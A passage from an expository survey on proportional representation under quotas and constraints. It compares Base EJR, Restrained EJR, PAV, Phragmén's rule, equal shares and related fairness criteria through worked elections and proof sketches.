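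- If the group claims eight seats, the others can ask for 8 × 59/41 ≈ 11.5, which means 11 in practice. Even if they want all 11 in C_2, nine seats remain there, so the group deserves eight.
- If it claims nine, the others can ask for 12. That leaves only eight seats in C_2, so the group does not deserve nine.

Now suppose the group also shares four candidates in C_1, so that it could fill 15 seats with no opposition. To hold it to nine, the others have to deny it six. The group has only 11 candidates for the 20 seats in C_2, so the others can take nine seats there without reducing its total. They therefore need 9 + 6 = 15 seats if they take them all in C_2. Spreading their seats would take more. For example, denying the group four seats in C_1 and two in C_2 would take 6 + 4 = 10 seats in C_1 and 9 + 2 = 11 in C_2. If a group with 41% of the voters claims ten seats, the others can claim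 only 14, which is too few to hold it to nine, so it deserves ten. It doesn't deserve 11, because the others could then claim 15, and 14 are enough to hold it to ten.

Agreement in C_1 therefore raises the group's claim from eight to ten. This is less than the twelve seats the group could claim if we applied EJR to each sub-committee separately, four in C_1 and eight in C_2. However, the member with four winners and the member with eight might be different people, whereas Base EJR guarantees that one member has ten.

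With matroid constraints, Base EJR also implies that the members of a group that deserves ℓ candidates approve at least (ℓ − 1)/2 winners on average. A similar guarantee holds for a single committee.

### Why the claims never conflict

Unlike SW-JR, Base EJR can always be satisfied, even if the constraints do not form a matroid. Masařík and colleagues prove a more general result, and their argument for Base EJR goes as follows.

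1. Find a group that deserves as many candidates as possible and set its voters aside. Repeat this with the remaining voters until no group deserves anything. Call the groups S_1, ..., S_p and the numbers they deserve ℓ_1, ..., ℓ_p.
2. Elect ℓ_r shared candidates for every group S_r. If this were impossible, there would be a smallest collection of groups that we could not serve together. Leave out any one group S_r from that collection and serve the others with a set T. Since S_r can't add its ℓ_r candidates to T, the set T must be larger than the others could fairly ask for, which means that |S_r|/n > ℓ_r/(|T| + ℓ_r).
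3. T has at most as many candidates as the other groups in the collection deserve together. So S_r's share of the voters is greater than its share of all the seats that the collection deserves. This is true of every group in the collection. But the shares of seats add up to 1, so the groups' shares of the voters would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.
4. Now take any group S that deserves ℓ candidates. When we first set aside one of its members, S itself was still available, so we must have chosen a group that deserved at least ℓ. That member therefore approves at least ℓ winners.

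This proves only that a suitable outcome exists. Finding the groups in step 1 is hard, as is finding cohesive groups for a single committee.

Other ways of extending EJR to constrained elections do not have this property. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) considers yes/no questions whose answers depend on each other, and finds that a version of EJR based on how many questions a group agrees on cannot always be satisfied.

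### How Base EJR compares with the sub-committee criteria

Masařík and colleagues do not discuss IW-JR or weak-SW-JR, so the derivations that follow are not in their paper. They are short, though.

Suppose the members of S share an approved candidate in each of several subsets, and those subsets have K seats in total. When does the group deserve one candidate? A set T can shut it out only by filling all K seats with other candidates. (If too few other candidates are standing, one of the group's shared candidates is bound to win.) So T needs at least K members, while the others can ask for at most (n − |S|)/|S|. The group therefore deserves a candidate if (n − |S|)/|S| < K, which is the same as

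|S| > n / (K + 1)

If a group agrees in every subset, K = k. Any group of n/k voters has more than n/(k + 1) members, so Base EJR implies weak-SW-JR. A group that agrees in only some subsets also has a claim, but it needs more voters.

The table shows how many of the 100 voters a group needs to claim one seat on the board of three women and two men.

| Where the group shares a candidate | Base EJR | IW-JR | SW-JR | Weak-SW-JR |
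|---|---|---|---|---|
| women only | 26 | 34 | 20 | no claim |
| men only | 34 | 50 | 20 | no claim |
| women and men | 17 | 34 | 20 | 20 |

The table shows why SW-JR could fail when five groups of 20 voters each approved a different man. Under Base EJR, a group that agrees only on men needs 34 voters to have a claim. At most two such groups can exist without overlapping, so two seats are enough. The table also shows that Base EJR and SW-JR are not directly comparable. A group of 17 voters that agrees on both women and men has a claim only under Base EJR.

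A group also keeps its claim when its members disagree slightly. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 voters agreed on nine of ten issues and scattered their votes on the tenth, and an outcome that went against them on all nine met both IW-JR and weak-SW-JR. Under Base EJR, with α = 0.99 and K = 9, those voters deserve to win all nine.

**Base EJR does not imply IW-JR**, even though its thresholds in the table are lower. A group with an IW-JR claim on C_j has at least n/k_j voters, so it also deserves a candidate under Base EJR. But Base EJR counts winners in any sub-committee, so the group member's approved winner may be outside C_j. In the election with 12 voters where SW-PAV chose {a, a′, b″, c″}, voters 1 to 6 had two approved winners each but none in the third sub-committee, where IW-JR entitled them to one. Their claim under Base EJR was still met, because it entitled them to only one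 winner in total.

Can one outcome always meet both? Nobody seems to have settled this, but for claims to a single candidate the answer is yes, by an extension of Aziz and Lee's proof. Start with the separate stage of their algorithm, which guarantees IW-JR. Among the voters who still approve no winner, choose as many non-overlapping groups as possible that each deserve a candidate. Take any m of these groups. Let K be the number of seats in the subsets where at least one of them shares a candidate, and K′ the number of those seats that the separate stage has already filled. By Aziz and Lee's counting lemma, the separate stage has represented at least a share K′/K of the electorate. Each of the m groups has more than n/(K + 1) voters, so

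m < (K + 1)(1 − K′/K) ≤ K − K′ + 1

So m is at most K − K′, the number of open seats in those subsets. This holds for any selection of the groups, so by Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching, we can assign each group its own open seat in a subset where its members share a candidate. After we elect those candidates, any other group that deserves a candidate must overlap with one of the chosen groups, since otherwise we could have chosen it too. At least one member of that other group therefore approves a winner.

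The argument doesn't carry over to groups that deserve two or more candidates, because their claim may not be met if a member has only one approved winner.

### Restrained EJR and the restrained core

Base EJR allows T to be any feasible set, even one that nobody would vote for. Mavrov and colleagues independently proposed an approach in which the other voters can keep only candidates who won.

They began with the core, the criterion that no group should be able to use its share of the seats to make all its members better off. Under quotas, a naive version of this criterion can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose there are 100 seats and ten groups, each with 10% of the voters and ten favourite candidates of its own, but at most ten of these 100 favourites can win. Whichever candidates win, some group gets at most one of its favourites. That group can object that its share is ten seats, enough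 for all ten, but only by ignoring the other nine groups, who want the same ten seats.

The **restrained core** takes the other voters into account. Suppose a group S has a share of k′ = |S| × k/n seats, rounded down. The other voters may keep any set of at most k − k′ winners that can be completed to a permitted outcome by adding k′ candidates. The group then adds up to k′ candidates of its choice, within the constraints. It has a valid objection only if it can make all its members better off whichever winners the others keep. In the example, the others can keep all ten of the winning favourites, so no group has a valid objection.

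#### How close to the core can we get?

Some elections have no outcome in the restrained core. Mavrov and colleagues prove this with an example that has four equal blocs of voters and six parties. Each pair of blocs has its own party, whose candidates only those two blocs approve. There are 6,400 seats, of which at most 6,000 can go to party candidates, and each bloc's share is 1,600 seats.

- The least satisfied bloc needs at least 1,125 approved winners. The other three can keep 4,800 winners, which leaves 1,200 party seats for this bloc, and 1,200 is 16/15 of 1,125.
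- The two least satisfied blocs together can always secure 2,800 party seats for candidates they both approve, so the second bloc needs at least 2,625.
- Each party winner satisfies two blocs, so the four blocs have at most 12,000 approved winners between them. The third bloc therefore has at most 4,125.
- The three least satisfied blocs can then deviate together, and each can raise its satisfaction by a factor of about 16/15.

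With approval ballots and a single quota, some group can always improve every member's satisfaction by nearly 1/15, or about 7%, when the committee is large. Without quotas, the restrained core is the same as the ordinary core. Mavrov and colleagues described the ordinary core's existence as an open question in 2023, but Becker and colleagues proved it in September 2026. The failure here therefore comes from the quota.

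The failure has a limit. Suppose each voter gives every candidate a value between 0 and 1, and voter i's satisfaction u_i is the total value they give the winners. Mavrov and colleagues consider the rule that picks the feasible committee with the highest sum of ln(1 + u_i) over all voters. They prove that under any constraints, no group can raise the satisfaction of every member i from u_i to e × (u_i + 1) or more, where e ≈ 2.72.

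To see why, suppose a group with a share α of the voters could do so. Remove k′ winners one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal takes the fewest points from the other voters. The others lose at most n(1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)) points in total. The group then adds its candidates, and each member gains at least ln e = 1 point, so the group gains at least αn in total. This gain is always larger than the loss, so the rule would not have chosen the original committee. If the group is half the electorate, it gains at least 0.5n points and the others lose at most 0.35n.

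The gap between 16/15 and e is wide. Under matroid constraints, which include SCV quotas, a polynomial-time local search lowers the factor from e to 2.

#### Two elections where the criteria disagree

**Restrained EJR** applies the same idea to groups with shared candidates. Such a group can object if, whichever winners the others keep, it can reach a feasible set containing more of its shared candidates than the number of current winners any member approves. Masařík and colleagues compare it with Base EJR in two elections.

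In the first example, 50 men and 50 women win seats. Half the voters approve the men m1 to m50, the other half approve m51 to m100, and nobody approves any woman. Suppose m1 to m50 win all the men's seats.

Restrained EJR allows this outcome. The second half of the voters has a share of 50 seats, but the first half can keep m1 to m50, and then no other man can be added. The second half's share therefore consists of women's seats, which no voter cares about. The outcome fails Base EJR, under which each half deserves 25 of the men's seats. Allowing it is a serious weakness of Restrained EJR, since gender quotas are common.

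In the second election, the committee has 20 seats, with at most 14 from each of two subsets, C_1 and C_2. Half the voters approve ten candidates from C_1. The other half approve three other candidates from C_1 and ten from C_2. Suppose the winners are seven of the first group's candidates and all 13 of the second group's.

Base EJR allows this, because the first group cares about at most 14 seats and deserves seven of them. Restrained EJR rules it out, because the second group can keep only ten winners and at most three of its candidates are in C_1, so the first group can always get all ten of its candidates. That seems the better result here, since each half of the voters gets ten seats and the second group has no reason to want 14 seats in C_1 when it likes only three of the candidates there.

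#### Combining the two

Masařík and colleagues' final definition, **EJR**, is the same as Base EJR except that T must be part of the outcome W, so the other voters can no longer block a claim with candidates who would never have won. Any outcome that meets EJR also meets both Base EJR and Restrained EJR, so it would be acceptable in both of the elections above.

One drawback is that a group's claim now depends on who else wins. Under Base EJR, a group can work out what it deserves from its own ballots and the quotas, without knowing how others voted.

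EJR can always be satisfied under matroid constraints, which include those of SCV. Masařík and colleagues leave open whether it can always be satisfied under other constraints, and no later paper appears to have answered the question. They show that an outcome satisfying Restrained EJR always exists, but that under some constraints every such outcome is Pareto inefficient. Any outcome satisfying EJR must then be Pareto inefficient under those constraints too. Base EJR never conflicts with Pareto efficiency, because a change that makes some voters better off and none worse off leaves every voter with at least as many approved winners. Base EJR therefore seems safer when the constraints aren't a matroid.

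### PAV and Phragmén's rule under constraints

Under constraints, PAV elects the feasible outcome with the highest PAV score. With SCV quotas, this rule is SW-PAV. Masařík and colleagues prove that PAV satisfies EJR whenever the constraints form a matroid, and that for any other constraints, PAV fails even Base EJR in some election.

The proof of the first part is another swap argument. Suppose a group S deserves ℓ candidates but every member approves at most ℓ − 1 winners. In the simplest case, none of the group's shared candidates has won. Let K be the number of seats in the subsets where the group shares candidates. For each of the K winners in those subsets in turn, consider replacing her with a shared candidate from the same subset.

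- A voter outside the group loses at most 1 point over all K swaps together.
- A member of the group with x approved winners gains 1/(x + 1) points from each swap that removes someone she doesn't approve, and her score stays the same in the others. There are at least K − x swaps of the first kind, so she gains at least (K − x)/(x + 1) = (K + 1)/(x + 1) − 1. Since x is at most ℓ − 1, this is at least (K + 1)/ℓ − 1.

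The changes therefore add up to at least |S|(K + 1)/ℓ − n. No single swap can raise the score of a PAV outcome, so this bound must be zero or less, which means that |S|/n ≤ ℓ/(K + 1). But the group deserves ℓ shared candidates, so the others can't fairly ask for K − ℓ + 1 of the K winners, which would leave room for only ℓ − 1. This means that |S|/n > ℓ/(K + 1), a contradiction.

This argument uses only swaps in subsets where the group has a candidate to offer, so the group doesn't have to agree in every subset, unlike in the proof that SW-PAV meets weak-SW-JR. Local search works here too, so a town can get the same guarantee in polynomial time.

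The city with a budget of £10,000 shows how PAV can fail without a matroid. Suppose 51 of 100 voters approve only the large project and the other 49 approve both small ones. The 51 voters deserve one project. But the large project scores 51 points, while the two small ones score 49 × 1.5 = 73.5, so PAV funds the small ones and the majority gets nothing. The swap argument fails here because adding the large project would mean removing both small ones.

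**Phragmén's sequential rule** is easy to adapt. Voters earn money at a constant rate and buy candidates they approve, as before, and after each purchase we remove the candidates who no longer fit the quotas. In the election with two seats in each of two sub-committees, where five voters approve {a, a′}, four approve {b, b′} and three approve {c, c′}, IW-PAV elected nobody the last three voters approve. Under Phragmén's rule, the five voters buy a at time 0.2 and the four buy b at 0.25. The first sub-committee is now full, so c can't be elected, but the other three voters buy c′ at time 1/3. The five voters buy a′ at 0.4, so every voter approves at least one winner.

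Masařík and colleagues show that this rule satisfies PJR, the weaker criterion that counts winners approved by anyone in the group, exactly when the constraints form a matroid. The proof shows that the definition of a fair claim closely fits the idea of buying seats. Suppose a group S deserves ℓ candidates but its members together approve fewer than ℓ winners.

1. By time ℓ/|S|, the group has earned ℓ, which is enough for ℓ seats. As it didn't get them, all its shared candidates must have been elected or removed by then.
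2. By the same time, the other voters have earned ℓ × (n − |S|)/|S|, so they have bought at most that many candidates by themselves. This is exactly the number they could fairly ask for.
3. The group deserves ℓ, so it could add ℓ shared candidates to the others' purchases. That would be a larger feasible set than the current winners.
4. In a matroid, we can then add one of those shared candidates to the current winners. So that candidate is neither elected nor removed, which contradicts step 1.

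The rule doesn't guarantee EJR, but it gives a group that deserves ℓ candidates an average of at least (ℓ − 1)/2 approved winners per member, the same bound as for Base EJR.

Phragmén's rule can fail Base PJR without a matroid, but these failures are not always a reason for complaint. Suppose all 100 voters in the city approve the large project and 68 of them also approve both small ones. Phragmén's rule funds the large project. Under Base PJR the 68 voters deserve two projects, so this outcome violates it. But funding the two small projects instead would give the other 32 voters nothing, and preferring that outcome means counting two £5,000 projects as worth twice as much as one £10,000 project.

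For budgets, it makes more sense to compare groups by the cost of what they claim, and to make voters pay each candidate's full cost. PAV then fails PJR by an unlimited factor, while Phragmén's rule fails it by a limited amount. Under Phragmén's rule, if a group with a share α of the voters deserves β candidates, its members together approve at least β(1 − α) winners, rounded down. A group with 10% of the voters is guaranteed about 90% of its claim, under any constraints. The guarantee shrinks as the group grows, to about half the claim for a group with half the voters.

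### Rules for graded and ranked ballots

An approval ballot can't show that a resident cares more about the finance seats than the planning seats. Skowron's *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* extends the theory to ballots on which voters give each candidate a number.

The definition of a fair claim is nearly the same. A group is entitled to β seats if it can fill them alongside any set that the others could fairly ask for. Each candidate the group would choose counts at the lowest value any member gives her, so a candidate whom two members value at 5 and 2 counts as 2. The seats' worth to the group is the sum of these values. EJR then requires that some member's satisfaction with the outcome be at least this total.

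PAV loses much of its proportionality if we put these numbers into its formula, so Skowron starts from Phragmén's rule. But voters should not always buy the first candidate they can afford. If a voter values one candidate at 10 and another at 1, and the second has more supporters, she may do better to wait for the first.

In **PropRank**, voters earn money at a constant rate. At each moment, every voter works out how large a part of each candidate that candidate's supporters could buy right away, and uses this to find the lowest payment per unit of value available to her. She refuses to pay more than that rate for any other candidate. When enough supporters are willing to pay, they buy the candidate, and the rule removes every candidate who no longer fits. Without the removals, the order of purchase ranks all the candidates, and the aim is for the top of the list to be proportional wherever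 we cut it off.

The other rule generalises the **method of equal shares**. Masařík and colleagues had found this hard because equal shares gives voters their whole budget at the start, and nobody knows what a seat should cost under general constraints. If seats cost too much, some groups can't afford the candidates they deserve, and if they cost too little, the constraints leave groups with money they can't spend. Skowron instead lets voters' money grow without buying anything until the candidates they would choose no longer fit together. The rule stops just before that point and makes the purchases. It then removes the candidates that no longer fit and starts again with the others. Skowron also tested these rules on real participatory budgeting votes.

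With ranked ballots, electing candidates in the order of a single proportional ranking, skipping any who no longer fit the quotas, can give a very disproportional result. Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron (2026) show this in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots*. Suppose voters decide many issues, each with two options, c_i and c_i′. A group of 51% ranks all the options c_1, c_2, ... above all the others, and the remaining 49% do the reverse. Two well-known proportional rules produce the ranking c_1, c_1′, c_2, c_2′ and so on, which alternates between the two groups' options. But c_1 wins the first issue and rules out c_1′, c_2 wins the second and rules out c_2′, and so on, so the 51% win every issue.

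Their solution is to consider the quotas at every step. A **solid coalition** is a group of voters who all rank some set of candidates above the rest. The Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which Aziz, Lederer and colleagues introduced for single committees, measures the strength of a coalition's claim by

(number of voters) / (number of winners it already has + 1)

At each step, it finds the coalition with the strongest claim and narrows that coalition's candidates down to one who still fits. In the example, c_1 wins the first seat, since 51 is more than 49. The larger group's claim then falls to 25.5, so the next seat goes to the other group. Since c_1′ is no longer available, that group gets c_2′. The two groups take turns from then on, and each wins about half of the issues.

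Kwacz and colleagues define proportionality for rankings with the same test as EJR, where T is part of the outcome. They prove that their version of the rule meets this definition for every matroid and can fail it for every other kind of constraint. The same boundary holds for PAV and Phragmén's rule. But the rule is a poor choice for approval ballots. Even for a single committee with 100 seats, it can leave every member of an ℓ-cohesive group with at most ℓ/9 approved winners, whereas PAV guarantees the members an average of at least ℓ − 1.

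## What fairness can be guaranteed when every sub-committee has one seat?

When every sub-committee has one seat, voters can't share a sub-committee, so a minority can only make up for losing one by winning another. Any useful guarantee therefore has to cover all the sub-committees together, and it can protect either individual voters or groups.

### What each voter can count on

Conitzer and colleagues start with fairness to individual voters. Each voter assigns a number to every option, and her satisfaction is the sum of her numbers for the winning options. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a restaurant, and Alice likes only Italian food and Bob only Indian. One of them must lose that decision, but if they also choose a film, the loser can pick it.

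**Proportionality** (Prop) requires that each of the n voters get at least 1/n of the satisfaction she would have if she decided everything herself:

Prop_i = (1/n) × Σ_t (value to voter i of her favourite option on issue t)

Alice and Bob can't both have this if dinner is the only decision. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose three weaker criteria:

- **Proportionality up to one issue** (Prop1): changing the decision on a single issue in the voter's favour would bring her up to Prop_i.
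- **Round robin share** (RRS): she gets at least what she could be sure of if the voters took turns to decide an issue and she went last. The others might decide her n − 1 best issues before her first turn, so she can count on her n-th best, then her 2n-th best, and so on.
- **Pessimistic proportional share** (PPS): she gets at least the total value of the ⌊m/n⌋ issues she cares least about, where m is the number of issues.

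Suppose two voters decide four issues, and one of them values winning these issues at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Her proportional share is 10/2 = 5. Her round robin share is 3 + 1 = 4, and her pessimistic share is 2 + 1 = 3.

| Issues she wins | Satisfaction | Prop | RRS | PPS | Prop1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| those worth 4 and 1 | 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| those worth 3 and 1 | 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
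| those worth 2 and 1 | 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| the one worth 1 | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| none | 0 | no | no | no | no |

PPS can be weaker than Prop1. Suppose two voters decide eight issues, and one of them cares equally about four and not at all about the others. Her pessimistic share is zero, so she can lose all four without violating PPS. Prop1 rules this out, because winning one of them would give her only half of her proportional share.

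### Round robin, leximin and Nash welfare

Three rules are natural candidates for meeting these criteria. Under the **round robin method**, voters take turns deciding the undecided issue they care about most. The **leximin** rule makes the worst-off voter as satisfied as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. The **maximum Nash welfare** rule maximises the product of the voters' satisfactions.

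The rules give three different results in an example adapted from Conitzer and colleagues, in which two heirs divide four objects. Heir 1 values the objects at 9, 9, 5 and 5, and heir 2 values them at 10, 10, 0 and 0. Their round robin shares are 14 and 10.

| Rule | Satisfaction of heir 1 | Satisfaction of heir 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin, heir 1 first | 14 | 10 |
| Leximin | 19 | 10 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 10 | 20 |

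Under round robin, heir 2 gets an object that heir 1 wants and she has no use for, so the result is not Pareto efficient. Leximin corrects this. It divides each heir's satisfaction by her round robin share before comparing them, since their numbers aren't otherwise comparable. Maximum Nash welfare gives heir 2 both of the objects she likes, because the product of the heirs' satisfactions is then 10 × 20 = 200 rather than 19 × 10 = 190. That leaves heir 1 below her round robin share.

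Round robin can also be inefficient when the decision isn't about dividing goods among the voters. Suppose two voters decide two issues. Each voter has an issue with an option worth 1 to her and nothing to the other voter, and both issues also have a compromise worth 2/3 to each voter. Round robin gives each voter a total of 1, but choosing both compromises would give each of them 4/3.

The table shows what each rule guarantees for public decisions in general.

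| Rule | Prop1 | RRS and PPS | Pareto efficient | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Leximin | half of Prop_i after one change | yes | yes | not unless P = NP |
| Maximum Nash welfare | yes | at least 1/n of each | yes | not unless P = NP |

Leximin meets RRS because round robin already gives every voter her share, and leximin's worst-off voter does at least as well as round robin's.

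The proof that maximum Nash welfare meets Prop1 is less obvious. Multiplying one voter's numbers by a constant multiplies every outcome's product by that constant, so the winner doesn't change. Assuming everyone gets something, we can therefore scale the numbers so that Prop_i = 1 for some voter i and every other voter's satisfaction is 1. Suppose Prop1 fails for voter i, whose satisfaction is u.

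1. If she decided every issue, her satisfaction would be n, so she would gain n − u, which is more than n − 1. The others have only n − 1 in total to lose. On some issue, then, her gain g is larger than the others' combined loss δ.
2. Change the decision on that issue in her favour. The product of the others' satisfactions falls from 1 to 1 − δ at worst, and hers rises to u + g, which is still below 1 because Prop1 fails.
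3. The new product is at least (1 − δ)(u + g), which is more than (1 − δ)(u + δ) = u + δ(1 − u − δ). This is at least u, the old product. So the original outcome did not have the highest product.

Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding an outcome that meets both PPS and Pareto efficiency is NP-hard, so any rule that guarantees both is hard to compute. When the task is dividing objects among people, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an outcome that meets both, and maximum Nash welfare always meets PPS and gives each person more than half of her round robin share. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether an outcome that meets RRS, Prop1 and Pareto efficiency together always exists.

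### Why these guarantees don't help a town

If 1,000 residents vote on ten issues, ⌊m/n⌋ is zero, so every resident's round robin share and pessimistic share are also zero. Prop1 is always met too, because a resident's proportional share is only a thousandth of the utility she would get from winning every issue, and winning her favourite issue would give her at least a tenth of it. Every outcome therefore meets all three criteria, including one in which 400 residents lose on every issue. Conitzer and colleagues say their criteria are most interesting when there are at least as many issues as voters. That condition suits a couple, a few heirs or perhaps three parties negotiating a coalition.

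The rules themselves can still work well in a large electorate. Suppose 100 voters decide ten yes/no issues, and 60 of them want yes on every issue while the other 40 want no on every issue.

| Rule | Issues won by the 60 | Issues won by the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-wise majority | 10 | 0 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 6 | 4 |
| PAV | 6 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 4 |
| Leximin | 5 | 5 |

Leximin ignores group size, so it would also split the issues 5–5 between a group of 99 voters and a single voter. Round robin gives only ten of the 100 voters a turn, and the result depends on who they are.

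PAV chooses the split with the highest score, where x is the number of issues the 60 voters win:

60 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x) + 40 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(10 − x))

The score is highest for a 6–4 split, at about 230.3, compared with 228.9 for 7–3, 228.3 for 5–5 and 175.7 for 10–0. Moving one issue from the larger group to the smaller one would lose the 60/6 = 10 points from the larger group's sixth issue and gain only 40/5 = 8 from the smaller group's fifth. Moving one the other way would gain 60/7 ≈ 8.6 from the larger group's seventh issue and lose the 40/4 = 10 from the smaller group's fourth. Maximum Nash welfare also selects 6–4, because the harmonic sum grows almost like a logarithm, and maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product.

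Under equal shares, each voter has a budget of 10 and each decision costs 100. The 60 voters in the larger group each pay about 1.67 per decision and run out of money after six. The 40 voters in the smaller group each pay 2.50 per decision and can afford the other four.

### A guarantee for every group

Real groups rarely agree on everything. Criteria like EJR protect only cohesive groups, and Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, cite evidence that such groups are rare. They propose a guarantee for yes/no issues that covers every group V, whether or not its members agree. If nobody abstains, some member i of the group must win more than

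(m/2) × |V|/n − 1

issues. With 100 issues, any 40% of the voters must include someone who wins at least 20 of them. Under issue-wise majority, a united 49% can lose on everything, which violates the criterion as soon as there are five issues.

Ideally, a group with 40% of the voters would decide 40% of the issues. The guarantee has a factor of 1/2 because the group's members may disagree with each other. Suppose half of all voters want yes on every issue and the other half want no. A rule that treats the halves equally gives each of them m/2 issues. If the group is the whole electorate, nobody in it wins more than half of the issues, so no fair rule could promise the group more.

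The criterion is loose when there are few issues. It allows Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters lose on most issues. In the five-voter example of that paradox, the outcome 111 easily satisfies the criterion.

PAV guarantees this much to the group's average member, not just to one member. The proof starts from the PAV outcome and reverses each decision in turn. Let voter i agree with r_i of the m decisions.

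1. Reversing the r_i decisions she agrees with costs her 1/r_i points each, so she loses at most 1 point over all of them. Reversing the other m − r_i gains her 1/(r_i + 1) points each. Her changes add up to at least (m + 1)/(r_i + 1) − 2.
2. No single reversal can raise the PAV score, so the sum of these changes over all voters is at most zero. This means that Σ_i 1/(r_i + 1) ≤ 2n/(m + 1).
3. The same bound holds if we add up only the members of V, since every term is positive. The numbers r_i + 1 can't all be small if their reciprocals have a small sum. By the inequality between harmonic and arithmetic means, the members' average satisfaction is at least (|V|/n) × (m + 1)/2 − 1.

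This argument works even if the members of V disagree on every issue. It relies on there being only two options, since reversing a decision then satisfies everyone who opposed it. With three options, changing the decision may satisfy only some of them.

If at least ℓ × n/m voters agree on ℓ issues, PAV gives them an average of more than 3ℓ/4 − 1 wins.

Equal shares also meets the criterion, but Skowron and Górecki prove a lower average for it, roughly a third of the group's proportional share of the issues, while PAV guarantees half of that share. With yes/no issues and no abstentions, equal shares leaves at most one issue undecided, whereas it can leave many seats empty when electing a single committee. If two issues were left undecided, the voters would still have enough money for both. On either issue, the yes side or the no side would have at least half of that money, enough to buy the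 decision.

#### Abstentions

Equal shares loses its guarantee if voters can abstain. In the example with groups of 60 and 40 voters, suppose everyone abstains on five of the ten issues. Each voter still has a budget of 10, so the larger group has 600 in total and can buy all five contested issues for 500, leaving the smaller group with nothing. A majority could therefore win every contested issue by adding items to the agenda that interest nobody. PAV isn't vulnerable to this and splits the five issues 3–2.

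Skowron and Górecki fix equal shares by turning it into an auction called **MeCorA**. Every decision starts with a price of zero. A group can reverse a decision by offering slightly more than its current price, and the voters who had paid for it get their money back. The auction stops when no group can afford another reversal. On the padded agenda, the two groups bid up the prices of the five contested issues until neither can afford all five.

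MeCorA and PAV can still give different results because they follow different ideas of fairness. Suppose two groups of equal size decide eight issues. One group wants "no" on all eight, and the other wants "yes" on the first four and has no preference on the rest. PAV gives the second group all four of its issues, so each group wins four. MeCorA splits the four contested issues evenly and gives the first group the other four, so the first group wins six and the second wins two. The same difference between equal satisfaction and equal influence arises with a single committee.

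### Electing ministers

A cabinet is another set of one-seat sub-committees, with many candidates per seat instead of two options. *Electing the Executive Branch* (2020), by Page, Shapiro and Talmon, proposes that citizens elect ministers directly, with separate candidates for each office. The method would also suit a party that has won several ministries in coalition talks and wants its members to fill them. If voters fill each office separately, a bare majority can choose every minister.

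Two versions of PJR apply to the k offices taken together:

- **Global PJR** covers any group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who share an approved candidate for every office. In at least ℓ offices, some member of the group must approve the minister.
- **Partial PJR** covers groups that share a candidate for only x of the offices. Such a group needs at least ℓ × n/x voters for the same claim.

For ℓ = 1, global PJR is the same as weak-SW-JR, and partial PJR extends it to groups that agree in only some sub-committees. Some cabinet always meets both criteria.

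Page, Shapiro and Talmon recommend **GreedyPAV**, the sequential version of PAV. A ballot that approves x of the winners so far weighs 1/(x + 1), and the candidate whose supporters' ballots have the highest total weight is elected next to her office. With blocs of 60 and 40 voters, the larger bloc wins the first office. Its ballots then weigh 30 in total, so the smaller bloc wins the second. If there are ten offices, the larger bloc wins six and the smaller bloc four.

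Officials can count the votes by hand. They strike each winner's name from the ballots, and the number of struck names on a ballot determines its weight. If a minister resigns, one more round fills her office and the other ministers stay. The replacement isn't known in advance, which might discourage a rival's supporters from starting a recall campaign.

In the simulations, GreedyPAV satisfied weak-SW-JR on all 1,000 sets of ballots in each setting, so united minorities always got some representation. One setting had 30 voters, ten offices and ten candidates per office, with random approvals. In another, a ninth of the 27 voters agreed on a candidate for each of nine offices, and everyone else voted at random.

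The first test is weak evidence, because large groups with no approved minister are unlikely to arise by chance. The rule's known failures in single committees also carry over. Chandak and colleagues point out that the rule violates global PJR when one such counterexample is repeated over six offices.

In *Election of Government Ministers* (2022), Lashover, Weiss and colleagues implemented GreedyPAV and tried it out in a survey. The rule counts all offices as equal, so the minority could get four minor ministries while the majority takes finance and defence. Page, Shapiro and Talmon also study offices that differ in power.

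### Issues that come up one after another

Many groups decide issues as they arise. A university department might hire one person a year, and if 20% of its members work on some topic, it seems fair that about one hire in five should too. In 2021, Laurent Bulteau and colleagues studied global and partial PJR for such sequences of decisions and conjectured that no polynomial-time method could always meet even the global version. Chandak and colleagues disprove this by showing that a polynomial-time rule from the 1890s always meets a stronger requirement than global PJR, without information about later rounds.

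They also define **global EJR** and **partial EJR**, which require that a single member of the group approve at least ℓ of the decisions. (They call the global versions "weak" PJR and "weak" EJR.) In their example, four voters make eight decisions.

| Voter | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| 2 | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| 3 | {d} | {e} |
| 4 | {d} | {f} |

Voters 1 and 2 agree on a in every round and are half the electorate, so they can claim four of the eight decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in six rounds and can claim three. The sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f meets partial PJR, but voters 1 and 2 approve only two decisions each. The sequence d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a gives every voter four decisions they approve and meets partial EJR. Base EJR, which Masařík and colleagues define for general constraints, is slightly stronger than partial EJR.

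How much a rule can guarantee depends on what it knows about the future:

| Rule | Needs to know | Global PJR | Partial PJR | Global EJR | Partial EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén's sequential rule | only past and present rounds | yes | yes | no | no |
| Equal shares | also the number of rounds | yes | no | yes | no |
| PAV | all ballots in advance | yes | yes | yes | yes |

**Phragmén's rule** needs a small change, because voters can't save up for an option that doesn't exist yet. Each decision now creates one unit of load, which is shared among the voters who approve the chosen option. The rule divides the load to keep the largest total load among these voters as small as possible, and it picks the option for which this maximum is lowest. Voters who have won little so far carry little load, so the options they approve are more likely to be picked. In the election with 60 and 40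 voters, the rule reaches 6–4 after ten rounds, when everyone carries a load of 1/10. Since the rule uses only past and current decisions, its guarantee holds whenever the sequence stops.

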